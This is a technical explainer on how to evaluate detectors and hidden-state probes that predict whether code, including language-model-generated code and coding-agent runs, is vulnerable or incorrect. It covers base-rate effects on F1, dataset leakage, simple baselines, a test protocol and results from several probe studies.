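Hand labelling has limits too. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers independently labelled 300 functions from three datasets and agreed on whether a function was vulnerable in 82% of cases. Many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. For example, a function that copies text into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length is safe if every caller checks first. The function's own text doesn't show whether it is vulnerable, so a detector that classifies such functions correctly from their text alone must be relying on something other than the flaw.

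### Scores that depend on the base rate

Studies of detectors often report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. A probe with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.84 if half the functions are defective, 0.59 if 10% are, and 0.24 if 2% are. F1 scores from studies with different shares of defective code are therefore not comparable.

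Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative when defects are rare. Only 2.7% of the functions in the test set that Ding and colleagues built are vulnerable, so a check that labeled every function sound would be 97.3% accurate. None of the five models they fine-tuned was more accurate.

Al Debeyan and colleagues (2024) report that vulnerable code can make up as little as 0.1% of a real project, and that researchers often leave out most of the sound code to make training easier. If they also leave it out of the test, they won't see most of the false alarms that the full project would produce.

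### What happened when the tests improved

Ding and colleagues created the PrimeVul dataset to avoid several of these errors. They had found that in one popular dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data. PrimeVul contains no such copies, even ones that differ only in spacing. They labeled a function vulnerable only if the security fix changed no other function, or if the public description of the vulnerability singles it out. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right. The training data come from the oldest 80% of the functions and the test data from the newest 10%, with all functions from the same commit in the same set.

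They also proposed a measure that suits the needs of developers better than F1. It sets the cut-off so that at most 0.5% of sound functions raise an alarm, then counts the share of vulnerabilities that the detector misses. The results for StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters that they fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed |
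|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68% | 69% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3% | 97% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18% | 90% |

The drop in F1 from 68% to 18% exaggerates the difference, because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul. But the share of vulnerabilities caught also fell, from 31% to 10%, according to the last column, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The other four models trained on PrimeVul missed 89% to 92% of the vulnerabilities.

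With this cut-off, StarCoder2 would catch about 72 of the 695 vulnerable test functions and could flag up to 126 of the 25,216 sound ones. Precision could therefore be as low as 36%, even with a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a project where 0.1% of functions are vulnerable, the same rates would give a precision of 2%.

PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their corrected versions, which share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 classified both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labeled both as not vulnerable in 88%. StarCoder2 is small and old by current standards, but newer models need the same tests.

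### Length and other simple baselines

A complex model may succeed only because it measures something simple. In an early version of Gurov's analysis, a line's entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are, seemed to protect it from deletion more strongly than any other feature. A reader suggested that entropy was a proxy for length. Longer lines have room for more different characters, and length alone explained 75% of the variation in entropy. Once Gurov accounted for length, the remaining variation in entropy had no effect.

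Something similar happens in vulnerability detection. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on code metrics, which are measurements of a program's text and structure. The classifier's F1 score was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best fine-tuned language model and about 4% for random guessing. The metrics carry some information about vulnerabilities, and the language model improved on them very little.

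The comparison matters for probes because a hidden state can reflect a function's length as easily as its correctness. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, trained linear probes on pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one corrected. With six open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the probes ranked the vulnerable version as riskier in 81 to 82% of pairs. Simply choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one was right in at least 87.5% of pairs, because security fixes usually add code.

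Cichoń and Dmitruk then looked at the 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies, so the probes detect something besides length. But in the 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the median probe ranked only 55% correctly. Much of what the probes had learned to recognise was the kind of code that fixes add, such as an extra check. Newly generated code has no fix yet, and such a probe might rate it as correct because it contains many checks, even if the necessary one is missing.

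Existing tools are another baseline. In Gurov's data, a model ranked lines by how likely they were to change soon. Of its top 40 lines, 80% did change, compared with 15% of random lines, but 37 of the 40 were obvious cases, such as leftover debugging output or lines too long for the project's formatter. With obvious cases removed and lines ranked within each project, programmers revised 49% of the top 1% within a year, compared with 21% of lines overall. The designer of a defect probe should likewise read the code that the probe ranks highest and set aside whatever a static analyser already reports.

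### Scores that mostly measure how often a model raises an alarm

Cichoń and Dmitruk found another way for a model to get a good score without detecting vulnerabilities. If half of the functions are vulnerable, a model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p has a precision of 50% and a recall of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + 2p). This F1 is 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.67 at p = 1, when the model flags every function.

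Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six sets of paired functions. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.67, but it flagged both versions as defective in 82% of the pairs and got both right in only 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1, 0.63, but got both right in 18%. Over all 42 combinations of model and dataset, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often the model flagged both versions and only 0.16 with how often it got both right, so a researcher who chose a model by F1 would mostly be choosing the one that flags the most functions.

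A model can also get both versions right by luck. Guessing by coin toss for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs, and 65 of the 68 models in the full study scored lower than that. But guessing would get both wrong equally often. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the pairs with both versions wrong from the pairs with both right, which gives zero for any model whose answers don't depend on the difference between the versions. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

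A probe's designer sets how often it raises an alarm by choosing the cut-off, so a looser cut-off can increase F1 without improving the probe. Paired accuracy avoids this problem because it compares two scores and needs no cut-off. But like ranking several attempts at one task, comparing a pair is easier than judging a single new function.

### Defects found per line read

Effort-aware evaluation counts the lines a person has to read rather than the number of alarms, because a 500-line function takes more work to check than a 10-line one. A typical measure is the share of defects a reviewer would find by reading the first 20% of the code in the predictor's ranking.

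Take six functions with 500 lines in total, four of them defective (the figures are invented):

| Function | Lines | Risk score | Risk per 100 lines | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Yes |
| C | 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| D | 40 | 0.6 | 1.50 | Yes |
| E | 40 | 0.2 | 0.50 | No |
| F | 20 | 0.4 | 2.00 | Yes |

The risk score ranks a defective function above a sound one in seven of the eight possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.875. But a reviewer who has time for 100 lines and starts with the highest score gets only halfway through A. Ranking by risk per line puts F and D first, and these contain two of the four defects. Reading the shortest functions first covers F, D and E in 100 lines and finds the same two defects without a predictor. An effort-aware result therefore needs a comparison with ranking by length.

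The measure suits a reviewer with a fixed amount of time, such as someone auditing a release. It is less suitable for alarms during code review, because each alarm interrupts someone even if the function is short. Ranking by risk per line also favours small functions, so it may cause more interruptions for each defect found.

### When Google and Meta showed developers the risk

A predictor can pass all these tests and still have no effect in practice. When Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed bug prediction across Google, they found no identifiable change in developers' behavior (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013).

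According to Peters (2013), who reviewed the study, Lewis and colleagues first showed volunteer developers the results of existing algorithms and asked what a useful predictor would need. The developers wanted it to give them something to act on, make its reasons obvious and favour files that were causing trouble now. One of the algorithms ranked files by how many bugs people had fixed in them. Lewis and colleagues adapted it to meet the last two requests, but it still gave developers nothing to act on, and they blamed the result on this.

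Boyter quotes the 2011 Google post's author as saying that developers sometimes already knew a file was a trouble spot, and when they didn't, the warning didn't tell them how to improve it. The warning also stayed after they had fixed the code, because the file had recently been faulty. Google worried that these warnings would drown out more useful ones and switched them off. The author thought automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, were more promising.

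A probe's score can at least fall as soon as someone repairs the code.

Meta had more success when the risk score triggered an action. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 code changes, the riskiest 5% according to a language model fine-tuned to predict production incidents. For about half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without resolving its warning. These changes received 6% more comments, and authors abandoned them 13% more often. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%.

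The trial shows that a risk score can change behaviour, but not that it prevented any defects. Its main evidence of lower risk is that 9.6% more changes ended up below the model's own risk threshold. Authors could clear the warning by getting under that threshold, so they had a reason to lower the score whether or not the code improved. Every change in the trial was high-risk, so the trial also can't show whether the extra reviewer would have helped just as much on changes chosen at random. Testing the score itself would require assigning the extra reviewer to a comparison group of random changes and counting the defects that reach users.

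### A test protocol for a probe

The following steps apply to any probe that flags defective code. The designer should write down the choices before looking at the test results.

1. Divide the data to match the planned use. Train on older code and test on newer code, with a gap long enough for people to have found most of the defects in the training data. Keep all attempts at one task, and all versions of one function, on the same side. Remove copies after stripping out spacing. If the probe is meant for new projects, test it on projects absent from the training data. The test code should also be newer than the language model's own training data, because the model may have seen public vulnerabilities and their fixes.

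2. Choose the layer, the token and any rescaling without using the test data.

3. Check the labels by hand. Reading 50 functions labelled defective and 50 labelled sound is enough to reveal a dataset like BigVul, where most of the vulnerability labels are wrong.

4. Keep the share of defective code close to what the probe will meet in use. If the test set has to contain more defects, calculate precision for the expected base rate from recall and the false positive rate.

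5. Run simple baselines on the same division of the data: length, code metrics, word frequencies and an existing static analyser. Also train the probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce it to guessing. If it still does better than chance, information is leaking.

6. Fix the cut-off in advance. Set it on separate validation data, for example where 1% of sound functions raise an alarm, and then leave it alone. Report the false positive rate that this cut-off gives on the test data, which may well be higher than 1%.

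7. Report recall, false positive rate and precision at that cut-off. Add paired accuracy where corrected versions exist, the share of defects found in the first 20% of lines, and AUROC within tasks as well as across them, since a probe that merely recognises hard tasks can do well across them.

8. Repeat the test over several periods and report the range. In Gurov's data, concordance for removed lines varied between 0.55 and 0.72 over five periods.

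9. Give confidence intervals that allow for similarity within projects. One way is to draw whole projects at random, with replacement, recalculate each measure, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. When Gurov stopped treating lines from one project as independent, the intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide.

The number of sound functions in the test set limits how accurately the test can estimate precision. Suppose a probe flags 81 of 100 defective functions and 9 of 900 sound ones, so its precision is 90%. Even if the functions were independent, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.9%. With the same recall, precision could be anywhere from 83% to 95%, so a test of 1,000 functions could not establish whether the probe meets Google's limit.

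## Building a probe that separates correct from incorrect code

A probe for finished code needs little data and almost no training time. Ribeiro and Devanbu trained theirs in less than four seconds on average, and one version used data from only five programming tasks. But a probe can easily learn to detect some property of its training programs other than correctness, and several published results look weaker once one checks for other explanations.

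### Collecting and labelling programs

Ideally, the programs come from the model whose code the probe will judge. Klassert had four open-weight models each write ten answers to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, then labeled an answer correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem. Klassert kept all ten answers to a problem in the same split to prevent leaks between training and test data.

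Klassert capped answers at 4,000 tokens, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano often used up the limit on reasoning before it wrote any code. It produced no usable program in 5,246 of its 10,550 LiveCodeBench answers. Klassert left these out, so the data lean towards problems that Nemotron could solve quickly, and seven in eight of the remaining programs are correct.

Tests also miss some faults. BigCodeBench has an average of 5.6 tests per task, and a program that fails only on inputs outside those tests is labeled correct. Strictly speaking, the probe therefore learns to predict whether code passes the benchmark's tests.

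Klassert generated the answers with vLLM, which is fast but did not expose hidden states. To collect them, Klassert ran each prompt and answer through the same model again in a slower library. The two programs gave slightly different token probabilities, so the probes used close reconstructions of the hidden states the model had while writing the answers. A live system would have to use the original states.

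### Choosing the layer and the token

CodeLlama 7B produces 1,920 hidden states for a 60-token function, one for each token at each layer. Most probes read only one of them. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu et al., 2025) introduced OPENIA, a probe that reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token the model wrote.

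An overlapping team then tested whether this was the best place to probe. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on different layers of three models and at four positions: the first and last tokens of the whole answer, and the first and last tokens of the code inside it. The last token of the answer worked best for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder 7B, but the last token of the code worked best for CodeLlama 7B. At the last token, F1 in Magicoder was 40% higher at the final layer than at the first, while in DeepSeek Coder it hardly changed.

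Vu and colleagues therefore built AutoProbe, which learns where to look. It takes the four positions at regularly spaced layers and gives each hidden state a weight:

αᵢ = exp(a · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a · hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is one of the hidden states and a is a list of numbers that AutoProbe learns during training. The weights add up to 1. For example, if there were only two hidden states, with a · h equal to 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. AutoProbe multiplies each hidden state by its weight, combines the results and passes them to a small classifier. Because the weights depend on the hidden states, they can differ from one program to the next.

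On more complex code, Vu and colleagues report that AutoProbe was up to 111% better than other methods at judging functional correctness, though this is the largest relative gain in any comparison, not the typical one. They also trained AutoProbe to predict whether code was secure. Its accuracy was 82 to 91% across six models, compared with 73 to 87% for OPENIA. The security labels came from two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, so AutoProbe had learned to predict what those tools would report, and anyone with the finished code can run them directly.

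### Fitting the probe

Two simple methods need only pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. Both search for a direction along which the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs differ. The direction is a list of numbers v with as many entries as a hidden state.

The mean-difference method subtracts one average from the other:

v = average h of correct programs − average h of incorrect programs

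The other method uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. It starts with the difference within each pair, subtracts the average difference, and looks for the greatest variation in what remains:

dᵢ = h of correct program i − h of incorrect program i

v = the direction of length 1 that maximises Σᵢ (v · (dᵢ − average d))²

In both cases, the score of a new program x measures how far its hidden state reaches along the direction:

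score(x) = σ × (h(x) · v) / ‖v‖

‖v‖ is the length of v. The sign σ is always +1 for the mean difference. A principal component can point either way, so the designer sets σ to +1 or −1, whichever gives higher scores to most of the correct programs in the labelled data. A high score means the program is probably correct, so a check built this way would flag low scores.

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, that the first was always 1 higher for a correct program, and that the second measured the program's length. Three pairs might have these differences:

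(1, 4), (1, −3), (1, −1)

Their average is (1, 0), so the mean-difference method returns a direction that measures correctness, not length. Principal component analysis subtracts that average, leaving (0, 4), (0, −3) and (0, −1). These vary only in length, so length is all that the resulting direction measures.

The mean difference fails in another way. If correct programs were usually shorter, the differences in (correctness, length) might be (1, −2), (1, −3) and (1, −1). Their average, (1, −2), gives length twice the weight of correctness, so a short wrong program could outscore a long correct one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off, because principal component analysis can lose correctness altogether if something else varies more, while the mean difference mixes correctness with everything else that systematically separates the two groups.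 In their experiments, the mean difference was generally better on both HumanEval and BigCodeBench.

A designer can also train an ordinary classifier on single labelled programs instead of pairs. OPENIA uses a small neural network with two hidden layers. Klassert compared such networks with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and found AUROC differences of at most 0.02 for four models on two benchmarks. Using two tokens instead of one did not consistently help, and neither did a network that processed every token of the code in order. For Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, that network lowered AUROC by 0.11.

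### Setting the cut-off

Klassert's probes estimate the probability that a program is correct and classify the program as correct if that probability is above 0.5. With this cut-off, the Nemotron probe reached an F1 of 0.96 on LiveCodeBench.

That F1 is close to perfect partly because it measures how well the probe identifies *correct* programs, and 4,641 of the 5,304 programs in the data were correct. A rule that called every program correct would have a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.93. For Qwen3-Coder, only 58% of the programs were correct, so the same rule would have scored 0.74. The probe for that model had an F1 of 0.85, which is lower than the first probe's but a larger improvement over the rule.

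An F1 of 0.96 also doesn't determine how many faulty programs the probe would catch. Of 1,000 Nemotron programs, 125 would be wrong. With this F1, the probe could catch about 48 of them with no false alarms, or all 125 with about 70 false alarms.

Klassert, Bui et al., and Vu et al. report how well their probes classify programs, but none of them reports recall at a false positive rate of about 1%, which code review would require.

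### Accuracy on new tasks and in existing projects

Bui and colleagues tested OPENIA on five models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. When the test tasks were new but came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, OPENIA classified 73 to 79% of programs correctly. They also asked o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge the same code, and it got 75 to 86% right.

The gap widened when they trained OPENIA on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval. OPENIA's accuracy was 56 to 69%, against 93 to 97% for o4-mini. HumanEval had been public for years, so its solutions may have been in o4-mini's training data, which could have raised its score. But OPENIA also did worse than a baseline that calls every program correct. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B solved HumanEval tasks in 79% of its attempts, so the baseline would have been 79% accurate on its programs, compared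 with 65% for OPENIA. For Magicoder, the figures were 73% and 56%.

A harder benchmark, DevEval, asks the model to complete functions in existing software projects. Most attempts failed:

| Model that wrote the code | Share of programs incorrect | Accuracy of OPENIA | Accuracy of o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 80% | 81% | 73% |
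| CodeLlama 13B | 84% | 81% | 77% |
| Magicoder 7B | 76% | 77% | 70% |

OPENIA was more accurate than o4-mini for four of the five models, but calling every program incorrect would have been about as accurate as OPENIA. (The first column covers the whole dataset, and the share in the test portion may differ slightly.) OPENIA's labels were still informative, because across the experiments, programs it labelled correct passed their tests 50 to 250% more often than those it labelled incorrect. A team could use the labels to decide which programs to review first, though the accuracy figures alone would not justify relying on them.

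### Picking one program out of four

Ribeiro and Devanbu used their probe on an easier problem, picking the benchmark's own solution over three failed attempts by stronger models. They used the 457 BigCodeBench tasks that all three models had failed. They found the direction by principal component analysis on only 46 tasks, chose the layer on another 46, and tested on the rest.

The comparison with token probabilities strengthens the suspicion that the probe partly detected who wrote the code. If the models had chosen the candidate to which they assigned the highest probability, they would have picked the benchmark's solution in only 5 to 6% of tasks, far less often than by guessing. They tended to assign the correct program a low probability compared with the other three candidates, which other language models had written. A probe could therefore do well by preferring code that doesn't look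 like a language model's.

This shortcut was no longer available when each model ranked ten of its own attempts. The table compares the two tests on BigCodeBench, with directions fitted on the same benchmark. Guessing gives the right candidate out of four in 27.5% of tasks.

| Model | Correct program chosen out of four | Top-ranked of its own ten attempts correct | Random one of the ten correct |
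|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 54.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 50.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 56.3% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

All four probes did worse than a random pick. They may still have learned something about correctness. Three stronger models had failed these tasks, so there were few correct attempts to find, and Mistral's 1.4% is five tasks out of 367. Directions fitted on other data did slightly better than random for some of the models. On HumanEval, where the models succeed more often, ranking raised Qwen's success from 64.5% to 85.1% but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%. Still, someone using the probe to choose among a model's attempts at hard tasks could not rely on getting the 50 to 56% from the first test.

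### How much the setting matters

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested how much these results depended on the way the probe was built. They kept the same four models and sets of candidates, and varied the method, tokens, prompt, and source of the training pairs, for 576 combinations in all.

The best combination on BigCodeBench performed far better than the original. It used the mean difference, averaged the hidden states over all the response tokens, and showed the model only the task and the code, without mentioning correctness. With this combination, the four models picked the correct program in 71 to 77% of tasks, compared with 25% by chance. Using the last token instead of the average reduced accuracy to 48 to 54%.

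On HumanEval, the order reversed, with the last token giving 65 to 75% and the average 50 to 64%. The best combination there also differed from model to model.

The probe's accuracy also depended on the prompts, mostly on how the fitting and test prompts were combined. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the direction on BigCodeBench with a prompt that told the model to consider how correct the code was, and read the last token. The probe chose correctly in 63 to 69% of tasks when they used that prompt again in the test, but in only 37 to 55% when they left the instruction out.

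The largest losses came from changing the training data. They took the combination that had reached 71 to 77% and fitted it on pairs from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. It then picked the correct BigCodeBench program in 36 to 41% of tasks for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. With a small set of tasks that a language model had invented, the range for all four models was 16 to 28%, which is about chance. The averages over all combinations followed the same pattern:

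| Source of the training pairs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Invented tasks | 22% | 42% |

A team with its own codebase should expect to collect its own programs to train the probe on. It should also use its own validation data to choose the layer, tokens and prompt, since the settings that work best on a published benchmark may work poorly on other code.

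The 71 to 77% result has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the correct candidate was still always the benchmark's own solution. Averaging over every token might even make an author's style easier to detect, since style affects the whole program. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat the test in which models rank their own attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting correctness.

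### Programs that differ only in the fault

One way to remove style from the training data is to start with a correct program and break it. Ribeiro and colleagues applied 20 kinds of small edit, such as replacing a plus with a minus, changing a constant or deleting a statement. Such an edit could have produced the bug in the odd-numbers function by changing only `range(0,` to `range(1,`. They ran the benchmark's tests on each edited program, called a mutant, and kept those that failed. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

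They expected a direction fitted on these pairs to be better, since each pair differed only in the fault. On BigCodeBench, it ranked the original above its mutant in 83.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But on the usual choice among four candidates, it picked the correct program in only 19.6% of tasks, below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 56.7% average for directions fitted on ordinary failed attempts. Accuracy fell much less on HumanEval, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

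Part of the problem was that the layer best at separating originals from mutants was not the best at ranking independent attempts. Choosing the layer on benchmark candidates instead raised the BigCodeBench result from 19.6% to 32.9%. The direction itself was also worse than the one from ordinary attempts, reaching only 36.8% even with the best possible layer, compared with 61.6%.

To add variety, Ribeiro and colleagues also had a larger model rewrite the mutants with new variable names and a different structure, and kept only the rewrites that failed in the same way as before. Adding these to the training data changed almost nothing, which suggests that the mutants' close resemblance to the original code was not the main obstacle.

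They attribute this to a difference in kind between the two tasks. A language model's failed attempts may use another algorithm altogether, and a probe that can tell a program from a damaged copy has not learned to judge independent solutions. They add that the edits may not resemble the mistakes models make.

A more specific but untested possibility is that a probe trained on mutants may learn to prefer natural-looking code, because random edits can leave code that few programmers would write, such as `if True:`. On BigCodeBench, the models gave the wrong candidates higher token probabilities than the correct one, so such a probe would do worse than chance. On HumanEval, token probabilities picked the correct program in 21 to 37% of tasks, close to chance, so the same preference would do less harm, which is consistent with the smaller loss there.

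High accuracy on pairs of original and broken programs is weak evidence that a probe can judge new code. The failures in its training data should be real, preferably produced by the model it will oversee.

### Judging single answers from newer models

Klassert's results come closest to this. Klassert tested four models from the second half of 2025, trained probes on each model's own failures, and used each probe to score one answer at a time. The table gives AUROC for XGBoost probes that read the final layer, either at the first token of the answer or at the last token of its code.

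| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token | LiveCodeBench, last code token | BigCodeBench, first token | BigCodeBench, last code token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The first-token figures are surprisingly high, given that the model has written no code at that point. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems in roughly equal parts, so a probe can do well by recognising the hard ones. For Qwen3-Coder, reading the whole program raised AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.90.

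Reviewers can often see that a problem is hard, and would rather know whether a particular attempt succeeded. AUROC within each task would measure how well the probe distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones, but Klassert doesn't report it. The last-token probe may well detect real faults that happen to correlate with difficulty on these benchmarks, but an overall AUROC of 0.90 can't establish whether it detects faults or difficulty.

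BigCodeBench was harder for every probe. Its tasks depend on outside libraries, and Klassert's prompts for these results omit the worked examples that LiveCodeBench provides. Adding examples improved the probes for GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron but not for the other two models.

Probes were less accurate when tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. On LiveCodeBench, probes trained on BigCodeBench scored between 0.73 and 0.82, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for probes trained on LiveCodeBench itself. On BigCodeBench, probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored between 0.58 and 0.65, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for probes trained on BigCodeBench. These scores are slightly inflated because Klassert reports whichever token position did best in each test. When Klassert left all tasks from one area, such as cryptography or networking, out of the BigCodeBench training data, scores in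 that area fell by an average of about 0.02 or less. The probes thus transferred better to unfamiliar libraries than to a different style of task and prompt.

On an existing set of Qwen3-Coder answers, Klassert's probe classified 85.3% correctly, compared with 82.7% for the most accurate of six methods that adjust the model's own confidence after the fact. The probe's estimated probabilities also matched the outcomes more closely. However, some of the answers contain no program, which may make them easy to recognise as failures.

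### Finding the faulty line

To train a probe on single lines, Klassert needed to know which lines were wrong. Klassert gave Nemotron each incorrect LiveCodeBench program and asked it to repair the program with as few changes as possible. Nemotron had up to four tries, and the first version that passed the tests became the reference. Any line of the original that differed from the reference was labelled faulty. Klassert checked 100 labelled samples by hand, and the labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90% of them.

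In Qwen3-Coder programs already known to be wrong, the probe placed at least one faulty line in its top three 81% of the time. Random ranking would have achieved 59%, because 42% of all lines in these programs counted as faulty. That is about 10 lines in a 25-line program, so many of the "faulty" lines may be ones that Nemotron rewrote incidentally. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is arguably better, despite the lower success rate. The probe placed a faulty line in its top three for 71% of programs, compared with 38% for random ranking, and only 17% of the lines counted as faulty.

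Finding faulty lines is much harder when correct programs are included, because a smaller share of the lines is faulty. In one set that combined correct Qwen3-Coder programs with programs containing only small faults, 1.2% of lines were faulty. The probe separates good lines from bad about equally well with or without correct programs, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.76.

Suppose a probe flags half of the faulty lines and 20% of the correct ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of this size. In programs known to be wrong, where 42% of lines are faulty, about 64% of the flagged lines would be faulty. In the mixed set, only 3% would be, so a developer would have to check more than 30 flagged lines for each faulty one.

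F1 is a misleading measure of this difference too. With faults of all sizes included, the best F1 for Qwen3-Coder was 0.32 in the mixed set and 0.65 in programs known to be wrong. Flagging every line would have scored 0.24 and 0.59, so the probe improved on that baseline by a similar amount in both cases.

Klassert proposes using the first probe to pick out suspicious programs and then the second to rank their lines. The 81% doesn't apply directly to this arrangement, because it holds only when every program reaching the second probe is wrong. The first probe will also pass along some correct programs, and the second will still flag three lines in each as suspicious.

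## Predicting failure before and during an agent's work

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step it reads files, edits them or runs a command, and the result is added to the text it reads before the next step. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 22,714 runs of such agents, with a median length of 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens.

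A warning that a run will fail is more useful the earlier it comes. In a run of 36,000 tokens, stopping after 5,000 saves 31,000, while stopping after 30,000 saves only 6,000. A warning before the agent starts could save all 36,000. After the last step, a warning can only prompt a reviewer to read more carefully. But early warnings are harder to produce, because the agent has done little that could reveal a failure.

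### A prediction from the prompt alone

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 LiveCodeBench tasks to the open-weight model Qwen3-4B and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The model's first attempt passed the tests in 40.1% of tasks. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted which attempts would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks in each split.

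Prompt length is an obvious shortcut, since length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove it, Di Cicco took each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt's length, and kept only the difference:

residual = h − (a + c × prompt length)

A probe trained on these residuals still reached 0.842. The subtraction removes only the linear effect of length, but three nonlinear models that used length alone did no better than 0.657, so length can't explain most of the result.

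A probe could predict failure largely from the wording of the prompt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained similar probes on LiveCodeBench and compared them with a classifier that used only the word frequencies in the problem. They counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. For Qwen2.5-Coder models with three and seven billion parameters, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, and the word-frequency classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84. Most of what the probes detected was therefore present in the wording of the problem. Di Cicco didn't run this comparison, so it is unclear how close a word-frequency classifier would come to 0.842.

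The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues were also less accurate for a stronger model. GPT-OSS-20B solved 77 to 79% of the tasks, and the AUROC of its probes was only 0.67 to 0.71. On mathematics problems, a higher reasoning setting raised the same model's success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% and lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, plausibly because the outcome then depends more on reasoning that the model hasn't yet done when the probe is applied. A nonlinear probe recovered much of this loss, reaching 0.76, but nonlinear probes did not help on code.

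The prediction could still be useful for a weak model, because retrying rarely works. Qwen3-4B failed 266 of Di Cicco's tasks on the first attempt. It solved only 20 of them in up to four more attempts each, with its previous code and the error message in the prompt, so most would have been better sent elsewhere from the start.

### Reading the program while the agent edits it

Silva and colleagues asked what a model's hidden states contain during a run. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from issues in real software projects. Each model made up to ten attempts at each task. After every edit, Silva and colleagues checked four properties of the program:

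- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes all the benchmark's tests for the task
- whether it fails fewer tests than before the agent started
- whether it fails any test that it passed before the agent started

Each label applied to everything the agent wrote until its next edit. Silva and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every fifth token, trained linear probes at five layers, and kept all attempts at the same task on one side of the split. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

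| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50, as they should. The middle layers usually worked best.

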